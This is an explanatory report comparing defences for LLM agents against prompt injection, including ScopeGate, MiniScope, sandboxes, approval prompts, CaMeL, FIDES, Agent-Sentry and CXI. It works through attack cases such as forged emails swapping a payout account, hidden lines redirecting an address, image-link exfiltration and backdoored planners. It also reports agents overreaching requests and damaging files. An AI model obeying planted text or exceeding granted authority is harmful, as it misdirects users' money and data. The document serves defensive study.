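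Operators can put the function inside the application, in a small program beside it, or in a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic tested it inside the application and argues that location doesn't matter as long as every call with side effects goes through the function. The check protects only if the application then runs the same action that was checked.

### Keeping the policy out of the model's reach

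ScopeGate's policy is out-of-band, meaning that an operator writes it and keeps it where no model output can change it. To see what this achieves, let $\Pi$ be the policy and $A_\Pi$ the set of calls it permits. Planted text $d$ can influence the call $c$. If it can't influence $\Pi$, then whatever the attacker writes,

$$c \text{ runs} \implies c \in A_\Pi.$$

A single hijacked call can therefore do no more harm than the worst action the operator has permitted. The operator can work out this limit in advance by reading the policy, without knowing anything about the model or the attack.

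If the model wrote the policy after reading the merchant's email, $\Pi$ would depend on $d$ as well, and the guarantee would fail. The same forged message could put `acct_ATTACKER_999` into both the call and the verified set.

Besides excluding model output, Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay fixed for the length of a conversation. The software must not refresh the policy over any network route that the model can reach. Keeping the policy fixed is inconvenient because a merchant who verifies a new account halfway through a conversation would have to start another conversation before the agent could use the account.

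An out-of-band policy can still be wrong, because the set $A_\Pi$ of calls it permits is rarely the same as the set $A$ of calls that are really authorised. For example, if a merchant has verified both a business account and a personal one, an injection could switch payouts from one to the other. That call is in $A_\Pi$ but not in $A$. The attacker gains nothing directly, but the merchant might miss a tax payment.

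### Small samples and what they can establish

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared inputs that ScopeGate should refuse, including altered spellings of permitted names, values of the wrong type, unusual amounts and missing keys. ScopeGate allowed none of them. He had earlier used the same inputs to find and fix a mistake in a prototype's money check.

He then used a language model, GLM-5.2, as an attacker for 40 rounds, telling it the reason for each denial so that it could adjust. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Nine other rounds produced malformed output, and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In the payment scenarios, ScopeGate also stopped all 30 payout changes that Latam-GPT, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini attempted. In a separate test, it refused none of the ten legitimate calls.

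If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$.

| Test | Failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attack inputs | 0 of 48 | 6% |
| Attempts by the adaptive attacker | 0 of 29 | 10% |
| Legitimate calls refused | 0 of 10 | 26% |

Even these bounds are generous to ScopeGate, because they assume a random sample. Mellafe Zuvic, who built the control, also chose the prepared inputs and had already used them to repair it. The 30 payout denials are less informative than they look, because a deterministic function that refuses an account once will refuse it every time. Ten legitimate calls are little evidence of how ScopeGate would handle the thousands a business makes, particularly if some involve new customers or accounts. Mellafe Zuvic describes the zeros as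 bounded by his inputs, his attacker and his 40 rounds.

A larger sample would help measure false refusals but could never prove that ScopeGate is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that the designer has anticipated every threat. An attacker needs only one input that nobody tested. Because ordinary use doesn't reveal the mistakes in protection mechanisms, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping them small enough to inspect line by line. ScopeGate's decision procedure fits on half a page, and reading it is probably better evidence of security than the results on the 48 inputs. But a reader also has to inspect the policy, the tools behind the check and every route by which a call could reach those tools.

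### MiniScope and least privilege

Listing permitted values for every argument is a lot of work. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tried to apply another of the 1975 principles, least privilege, without asking anyone to write a policy. Least privilege means a program should hold only the permissions its job requires.

MiniScope starts from permission groups that services already publish. Under OAuth, the standard that lets users give an application access to an account without sharing their password, a service sorts its functions into scopes, such as reading calendar events. MiniScope compares these scopes, and if one permits everything another does and more, it ranks the larger one as more sensitive.

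When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. If $x_v$ is 1 when scope $v$ is in the set and 0 otherwise, it solves

$$\min \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \text{ covers } e} x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every call } e.$$

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call wouldn't always work, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions are available through more than one branch of its hierarchy. If the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't yet granted, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse or allow them once, for the session or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and attaches them to a call only after checking that the granted scopes cover it.

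In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets permission to read mail, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent's new plan needs permission to send and delete messages, so MiniScope asks for full access to the mailbox. The user sees that this is too much and refuses. The task then stops, so the attack fails, but the reply isn't sent either.

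The approach is good at exposing unnecessary access. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their advertised actions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, advertised only reading messages but also had permission to change and delete them. Excess access is also common in agent skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, could take actions beyond the user's task.

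MiniScope increased task time by 1% to 6%. How much it burdens users is harder to judge, because Zhu and colleagues simulated the users. Over three months of simulated Gmail requests, 18% to 60% required confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

What counts as "minimal" in MiniScope depends on how it scores scopes. It counts the functions each scope opens, so a scope with two functions, one of which deletes everything, counts as less sensitive than one with five harmless functions. Developers can substitute another scoring method. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes might each be enough for a task without either containing the other. Choosing between them would then require a judgement about risk, which MiniScope leaves to the scoring formula.

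Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within permissions the user has granted, such as one that uses the same tool with different arguments. If a merchant asks only for a summary of the day's email, MiniScope's request for permission to change bank details would look out of place, and the merchant could refuse it. If the merchant has asked the agent to change the payout account, they have already granted that permission, and it also covers a change to the attacker's account. The researchers kept permissions coarse so that users wouldn't have to approve every recipient or file.

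"Always allow" also stores the result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to treat such stored results with suspicion. The user granted the permission for an earlier task, and it may not be appropriate for the next one.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits where a program can act, so nobody has to understand what the program does. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early form in which the hardware stored the lowest memory address a program could use and the length of the range above it, then checked every memory access against those limits. The program could not reach another user's data, whatever instructions it contained.

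Current sandboxes apply similar limits to files and network connections. OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with fixed rules and approval settings, and Claude Code offers sandboxing and rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular commands and paths. Sandboxing suits coding agents because nobody can list their commands in advance. If generated code tries to read a private key outside the project folder, the attempt fails whether the code came from a planted instruction, a backdoor or the model's own mistake.

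Cutting off an agent's network connection also blocks useful work, such as installing a package or looking up documentation. Each exception the operator makes is another opening to secure, as with the file-transfer helper in Semantic Kernel.

A sandbox can't assess an action sent over a connection it allows. The payout call would go to the payment service over a connection the agent is supposed to have. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish isolation, which prevents information from flowing between compartments, from confinement, which lets a program use data but not release it. An email agent in a sandbox may be well isolated from the rest of the user's disk, but it isn't confined, because it can read private messages and send new ones.

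### Human confirmation

A person can judge things that a list or sandbox can't, such as whether the merchant really changed banks last week. Agents differ in how often they ask for approval. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude shows the function and its arguments before every call to a custom tool server, Codex asks only about riskier actions such as network access, and ready-made connectors for services like Gmail ask once, when the user connects them.

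The person needs the right information, though. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor the summary totals only. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both acceptable, and nothing in the file name shows that the file contains the full rows, so ScopeGate would presumably allow the call too. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

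In one study, 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests like this, with four different displays. Half the requests broke the user's stated limits.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
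| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With an ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. They clearly approved fewer when they saw more information. The effect of how the information was arranged is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the new one, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. Even with the best display, people approved about one in four unsafe requests.

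Real users might do worse than the volunteers, who made a dozen decisions in about 20 minutes and knew that deciding what to approve was their whole task. A user whose agent makes hundreds of legitimate requests for each malicious one has much less reason to stay alert.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. At 33 seconds each, 100 careful decisions would take about 55 minutes. In 31 reports, the prompt hadn't included enough information. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever the script contains.

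An approval therefore doesn't show that the user examined the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. This matters for any tool that learns from past approvals or offers to extend an approval to the whole session. The study also describes a practitioner who refused several requests, then saw the agent try a different approach and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the intended boundary.

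Confirmation seems best suited to actions that are rare, serious and easy to describe, such as changing a payout account. A prompt that showed the old and new accounts and appeared a few times a year would have a fair chance of getting the merchant's attention.

### Open-ended tasks

The most serious objection to deterministic authorization is that people can't always say in advance what an agent should be able to do. Suppose a user types "find a plumber who can come this week and pay the deposit". The plumber's account isn't on any list, because nobody has chosen the plumber yet. A policy written beforehand can either permit payments to any account, which makes $A_\Pi$ far larger than $A$, or permit only known accounts, which blocks the task. Coding and research agents have the same problem with files, commands and websites.

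Some designers derive the permissions from the user's request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth for granting an operator, such as "initiate a transfer", instead of a complete operation that includes the amount and the recipient. The paper's proposed replacement, PAuth, authorises the operations that the user's stated task implies and checks them deterministically at run time. This should work well for "send Ana 80 dollars", which states both values. PAuth has less information for the plumber request, because the user hasn't named a payee or an amount.

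*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a related idea to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, starts with a prediction of the authority the task will need. The host software validates the prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output, so instructions planted in the repository come too late to raise the limit. If the agent delegates work to another agent, it can pass on only authority that falls within the same limit. The weakness is that the prediction comes when least is known about the task. If a bug turns out to be in a folder nobody expected, the agent either stops or needs someone to raise the limit.

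If a language model interprets the request or makes the prediction, these designs break Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no model output may enter the policy. They still offer a reasonable defence against planted text, because the model sets the limits before it reads any. They don't protect against a model with a backdoor or a router that alters the model's replies. An operator who trusts the model's supplier and connects to it directly might accept those risks.

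Models also tend to grant too many permissions even when nobody is attacking them. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a plan and a list of scopes and asked for the minimum set the plan needed. The commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open models managed 20% to 34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, the permissions Qwen3-30B chose covered on average 2.19 times as many functions as necessary. Newer models may well do better, but an ordinary solver already finds the exact answer once it has a plan and a weight for each scope.

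Companies can reduce the problem without predicting individual values. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a limit on permissions for each role, a classifier that narrows them to the current task, and a ban on certain combinations of permissions. Under such a ban, an agent that has personnel records open might lose the ability to email outsiders until the task ends. The classifier will sometimes be wrong, but it can't grant more than the role's limit. To write the bans, a company only has to decide which permissions are dangerous together, which is easier than listing every acceptable recipient.

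Users could also write the rules themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they have to translate their wishes into an unfamiliar language, so Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules in plain terms. Participants without a software background chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Other participants approved every action individually or left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The study had 113 participants.

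The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than individual approval did and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions until the agent was running. They then approved much of what it asked to do. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

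The overreach in this study came from the simulated agent, not an attacker. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan doesn't attribute the gap to any single feature. But the choice of "ask" makes sense, because few people would tell an agent that it may never spend money or that it always may. They want the decision to depend on the case, which a rule for a whole category doesn't allow.

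An operator can also divide the task. Finding a plumber is open-ended, but the agent needs little authority for it because it mostly reads websites and compares prices. Paying the deposit requires more authority, but only for a narrow step with two important values. The agent could search freely inside a sandbox and prepare the payment, while ordinary code holds it until the user has confirmed the payee, so the user answers one question instead of a dozen. Dividing the task works less well for a coding agent, whose edits are both open-ended and capable of doing harm. Someone still has to review the changes before the program goes into use.

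When a user says "pay the plumber's invoice" and the plumber is new, a list of approved accounts written in advance cannot include the plumber's account. A confirmation prompt that shows the account number helps only if the user can recognise it. A suitable rule would have to refer to where the account number came from rather than to the number itself.

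## Tracking where each value came from

To apply a rule about where the new plumber's account number came from, the framework needs a record of the number's sources, called its provenance. An ordinary tool call doesn't include this record. Several designs add it by having conventional software store and move the values, while the model that plans the task mostly works with their names rather than the values themselves.

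### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes requests from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other text that an attacker could have written, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the models and runs the tools.

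Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model writes an instruction to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller fetches the email but gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model then writes an instruction to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`, and the controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model writes an instruction to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user. If the email contains an order to delete every message, the order reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

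The controller must never pass free text from the quarantined model to the privileged one, because that text could carry the attacker's instruction. Willison allows an exception for output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

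Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, described a different weakness. Willison (2025) accepts the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and explains it with the paper's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, so nothing in the notes can add a step. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a hidden line in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller would then follow the plan as written but send the document to the attacker.

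### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, designed by DeepMind researchers, keeps the two models but adds an interpreter that records where each value came from. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the draft budget to Bob, whose address is in his latest email.

The privileged model acts as the planner. It receives Ana's request but not the email, and it writes a program in a restricted version of Python. The program might look like this:

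```python
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email, type=EmailAddress)
budget = get_file("draft_budget.xlsx")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=budget)
```

The interpreter runs the program one line at a time. On the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an email address. Here the email is forged and contains a hidden instruction to return `mallory@example.net`. The model returns that address, which passes the format check because it is well formed.

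The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the mathematics of such labels for FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. Let $W(x)$ be the set of people who could have influenced a value $x$, and let $R(x)$ be the set of people allowed to read it. If software or a model computes $v$ from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

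$$W(v) = \bigcup_i W(x_i), \qquad R(v) = \bigcap_i R(x_i).$$

A derived value inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If Ana, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. If an outsider could have influenced either document, they could also have influenced the summary.

By the time the program reaches its last line, the labels are:

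| Value | Who could have influenced it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | An outsider | Ana and Bob |
| `address` | Ana and an outsider | Ana and Bob |
| `budget` | Ana | Ana and Bob |

Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come only from Ana or be one she has already approved, `address` fails because an outsider could have influenced it. If the policy also requires everyone who receives a file to be one of that file's permitted readers, the call fails that check too, because `mallory@example.net` doesn't belong to Ana or Bob. The interpreter can then refuse the call or ask Ana to approve the recipient.

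The first rule would also stop the call if the email were genuine and the address really were Bob's, because the label shows only where the address came from. The second rule would accept Bob's real address only if the software already had a trustworthy record that it was his.

### Protecting the steps and protecting the values

The dual-model design protects the choice of steps, while CaMeL's labels also protect the values those steps use. Operators can protect some values more strictly than others. FIDES labels a tool call separately from each of its arguments, so a policy for `send_message(recipient, message)` can require a trusted call and a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. Without separate labels, an agent couldn't send a colleague a summary of a web search.

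Malicious text can still affect the content of a message. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the result to a co-worker. None of the emails can change the recipient or add a tool call, but one could cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary.

Qu and colleagues found the same limit when they rated CaMeL against their four integrity properties. They give it full credit for Instruction Integrity, because untrusted text can't change the program's steps, and for Data Flow Integrity, because labels control where data goes. They give it no credit for Judgment Integrity, because a misleading document can still distort a decision, or for Tool Integrity, because CaMeL assumes that tools do only what they declare.

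Labels also allow some indirect leaks. FIDES can guarantee what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning that an agent can't directly copy secret data to a place an outsider can read. But the agent's choices may still reveal private information. If an agent posts a public notice only when a private file mentions a merger, anyone who sees the notice learns about the merger. To prevent this, the framework would have to forbid almost every public action once the agent has read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

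### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL works best when the user's request determines the steps. The planner can write a program with a branch for each possibility it foresees, but for a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", the steps depend on the tasks in the app. The planner has to learn something about those tasks before it can choose a tool.

FIDES handles this by planning one step at a time and revealing some data to the planner. It hides a tool result in a variable only if showing the result would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential.

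If the planner needs a fact from hidden text, it can query the quarantined model and restrict the possible answers. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns yes or no, which the planner can safely read because one bit can't contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

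FIDES includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most

$$\log_2 k$$

bits of information. This measures how much an attacker can say to the planner, not how much harm the answer can do. If the question is whether a manager has approved a refund, the attacker needs only one bit. The calendar details would also still come from the email, so the attacker could choose a misleading time or an unwanted guest.

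Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. Their results therefore don't show how well this feature works.

The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* recommends building agents for narrower jobs. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and defences both depend on current language models. Its patterns limit the tasks an agent can perform, and its ten case studies range from simple operating-system assistants to software engineering agents. Because it describes a set of patterns rather than a single system, the paper has no overall score to compare with those of CaMeL or FIDES. Its advice fits the difficulty with the to-do app, because a developer can write a safe sequence of steps for paying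 known suppliers much more easily than for doing whatever is on a list.

### Security and task completion in FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent carried out the attacker's task 152 times. FIDES did so 21 times without policy checks and never with them.

The count of zero successful attacks depends partly on the researchers' judgement. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policies, and the researchers discounted all three after reviewing them by hand. The cases they discounted across the planners included blocked calls, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed only text.

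The labels also fit the benchmark closely, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real operator doesn't know which fields attackers will use, so they would have to mark more fields or risk missing one that an attacker uses.

The policies greatly reduced how many tasks the agents completed, even without an attack. The table gives the percentage completed with GPT-4o.

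| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with policies. FIDES therefore recovers some of the tasks lost to the policies, but still fails about half of all tasks. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, but a drop of 34 percentage points seems larger than that.

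FIDES did better with a better model, OpenAI's o1. Under policies, it completed 16% more tasks than the ordinary agent, and its travel score rose from 41% to 68%. It was only 6.3% behind the ordinary agent when the policies were turned off. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and models newer than o1 would probably make these mistakes less often.

FIDES also fails some tasks by design. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the transaction because the file is untrusted. The agent's next step depends on the data it reads in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks.

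Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. In one banking task, the user wanted the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so GPT-4o decided that a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the descriptions. The benchmark counted this as a success, and no policy prohibited it.

### Learning what normal provenance looks like

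*Agent-Sentry* learns normal patterns from an agent's earlier runs, so nobody has to write a policy for each tool. It adds fields to every tool's schema where the model must name each argument's source and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The software removes these fields before it runs the tool.

A classifier then compares the pattern of sources and calls with patterns from earlier runs, and allows or blocks the clear cases. For an unclear case, the software checks whether the sensitive values appeared in earlier legitimate runs and came from a trusted source this time. If the case is still unclear, a separate language model compares the action with the user's request.

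In one test case, some users ask the agent to email a colleague called Lily, while in other runs an injected instruction tries to send her a message the user never requested. A fixed list of approved recipients must either include Lily and allow the attack, or exclude her and block the legitimate requests. Agent-Sentry can use provenance to treat the two cases differently, because Lily's address comes from the user's request in one and from untrusted text in the other.

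In the paper's main result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a similar benchmark with more open-ended tasks. But the researchers derived the rules from the same recorded runs they used for the test. They argue that this matches the complete coverage a handwritten policy provides, but it makes these figures a poor guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests.

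On runs that the rules had not covered, Agent-Sentry blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. When the rules came from a different collection of runs, it blocked 95.0% and allowed 79.1%. A version with a machine-learning classifier allowed fewer legitimate runs in both tests (69.1% and 64.4%). The agents ran on models such as Qwen 3.5-35B and GPT-4o mini, and Qwen 3.5-35B was also the judging model.

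The same paper reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on the two benchmarks but had a utility of only 31.0%. CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per run, compared with about 5.5 for the rule-based version of Agent-Sentry. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, claims that the design "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark".

These claims are less contradictory than they look. Agent-Sentry's developers note that CaMeL scored 0% on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, which would lower the combined figure. They also replayed recorded runs through Agent-Sentry and counted how many it allowed, whereas CaMeL had to perform the tasks live. CaMeL's score therefore probably includes ordinary mistakes by its models. Agent-Sentry's developers have a stake in the comparison, so an independent test of both systems on the same live tasks would be useful.

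### Authority for each field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes CXI, a design that checks each field of a call just before execution. For example, a coding agent might read a failed test's log, which names a file and contains the word "approved". Trusted code can check that the file exists in the project and then allow its name to fill the `file_path` field. That permission doesn't extend to the `approval_state` field, so the word "approved" can't authorise anything. The agent may still copy the log into a comment as evidence.

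CXI also checks the effect of the call. For a code change, it compares the exact edits to the project with those that trusted code has approved. It also requires a single-use permission for each call, so hostile text can't repeat a legitimate action with the same values. The permission can depend on the steps already taken, so a policy could prevent an agent from sending a contract before removing the internal comments.

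All three checks must refer to the same action. If anything changes the call after a check, the permissions no longer match and CXI rejects the call.

In tests on 400 coding tasks, CXI ran no unauthorised action, and agents safely completed 231 tasks, or 58%. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output and 61 because no check had authorised the effect. In the other 35, the agent made an authorised change that didn't complete the task.

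Santos-Grueiro used four open-weight models, including Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and also checked recorded output from four commercial models. In one adversarial test, the open-weight models proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases, so the gate had many to refuse. A further 720 runs on AgentDojo also produced no observed escapes. Those runs covered six defence settings, so their 199 safe completions don't give CXI's completion rate.

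| Design | Benchmark and model | Security result | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, as tested for Agent-Sentry | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, several models | 99.3% of attacks blocked | 31.0% utility |
| FIDES with policies | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | No successful attacks after manual review | About 50% of tasks completed |
| Agent-Sentry, rules tested on new runs | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, several models | 93.2% of attacks blocked | 87.1% of recorded runs allowed |
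| CXI | 400 coding tasks, open-weight models | No unauthorised actions run | 58% of tasks completed |

The tasks and measures differ, so the results in the table can't be ranked against each other. CXI's zero for unauthorised actions shows that the gate followed its policy, but not that the policy was right, because an action counted as unauthorised only if the policy hadn't authorised it.

### The work of writing policies

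Someone has to decide what each label permits. For CXI, Santos-Grueiro classified 149 fields across 24 sinks and wrote 141 tests for the code that validates them. An initial review still produced 18 findings, including missing limits on where a value could go and approvals that relied on ordinary language. The system's creator made these mistakes, so an operator new to it would probably make more.

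CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison finds this worrying. He has worked in application security for two decades and says he still doesn't fully understand the permissions system of Amazon's cloud service. He hopes for carefully chosen defaults and a clear interface.

Agent-Sentry reduces this work but makes safety depend on the runs it has recorded. A new kind of legitimate request may look suspicious, particularly if the important values come from an email or file instead of the user. Its rule-based classifier also allows a call if no rule applies, the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

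A policy for the plumber's invoice could let the agent pay an account number that comes from the invoice the user named. This would stop an unrelated email from changing the number, but it would not stop a forged invoice, because the number would still come from the document the user named. Agent-Sentry concedes that its judging model won't reliably block a convincing fake invoice with the attacker's account on it. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, as Costa and colleagues point out, but the user still needs to know the plumber's real address.

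### Text shown to the user

These designs mainly control tool calls, but the user also reads text that an attacker may have influenced. In the dual-model design, the controller displays the quarantined model's summary without checking whether it is true. FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default, though an operator can apply a policy to them. Agent-Sentry excludes from its scope attacks that affect only the agent's answer, such as a false summary or a phishing link.

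Some displayed text causes software to act. If an answer contains an image, the user's browser fetches it from the address in the answer, and that address can contain private data. Willison recommends that assistants show only links and images that match an approved list of addresses. Software can treat the display like any other sink and check the labels on whatever goes into it.

A list of addresses can't stop an attacker who persuades the user to copy the data. In Willison's example, the assistant shows a block of encoded text containing the user's private data and promises a funny picture of a monkey if the user pastes it into a certain website. No tool call sends the data, so a policy on tool calls can't block it.

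Untrusted text can also pass from one agent to another. CXI lets an agent copy an untrusted log into a comment, but treats the comment as untrusted if another agent reads it. This works only if the second agent's software keeps the untrusted label or assumes by default that the comment is untrusted.

### If the planner is compromised

All these designs assume that the planner starts out trustworthy. Costa and colleagues include the language model among FIDES's trusted components, and Santos-Grueiro assumes that the attacker can't alter the model's weights. Gao and colleagues, whose detector infers provenance from a model's attention weights, assume an agent that is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that hostile text may mislead it but it has no hostile behaviour of its own.

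The labels depend on this assumption. CaMeL treats anything the planner writes in its program as the user's, because the planner has read only the user's request. Suppose the planner has a backdoor, and a phrase in a merchant's request triggers it. The planner could then write:

```python
update_payout_account(account="acct_ATTACKER_999")
```

The interpreter would label the merchant as the only person who could have influenced the account number, so a policy that trusts values from the merchant would allow the call.

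Luo and colleagues showed that an API router can cause the same failure by adding the line to a clean program. The rule for combining labels still works, but the starting label is wrong. Strictly, $W$ should include the model's supplier and the router's operator for every value in the program, but then every action would have an untrusted source and the agent could do nothing.

The quarantined model needs less trust than the planner because CaMeL already labels its output according to the untrusted text it reads. A backdoor in this model would therefore give an attacker little more control over tool calls than a successful prompt injection would. An operator can focus on the planner by choosing its supplier carefully and using a direct connection or signed replies. The quarantined model still poses a privacy risk, because it reads the user's emails and files, and a router on its connection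 could copy them. CaMeL's developers suggest that a smaller model on the user's own machine could do this work.

CXI might stop some attacks by a compromised planner, although Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim this. It requires a trusted source to authorise the actual value in a protected field. If the policy accepts only accounts in the merchant's verified records, CXI would refuse `acct_ATTACKER_999` regardless of who wrote it, as would a check against a fixed list of accounts.

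Agent-Sentry is weaker here because it relies on the model to report its own sources. A compromised model could attribute the attacker's account to the merchant's request. The software checks whether a copied value appears in the reported source, so it could detect the false attribution, but it might then leave the decision to another language model.

The new plumber has no verified account to compare against. A compromised planner could write the attacker's account number directly into the program, and CaMeL would label it as the user's. The interpreter could catch this by searching the user's request for the number, since the user never typed it. But if the program instead takes the number from a different invoice sent by the attacker, checking the number alone won't help. The policy would have to specify which invoice the user meant.
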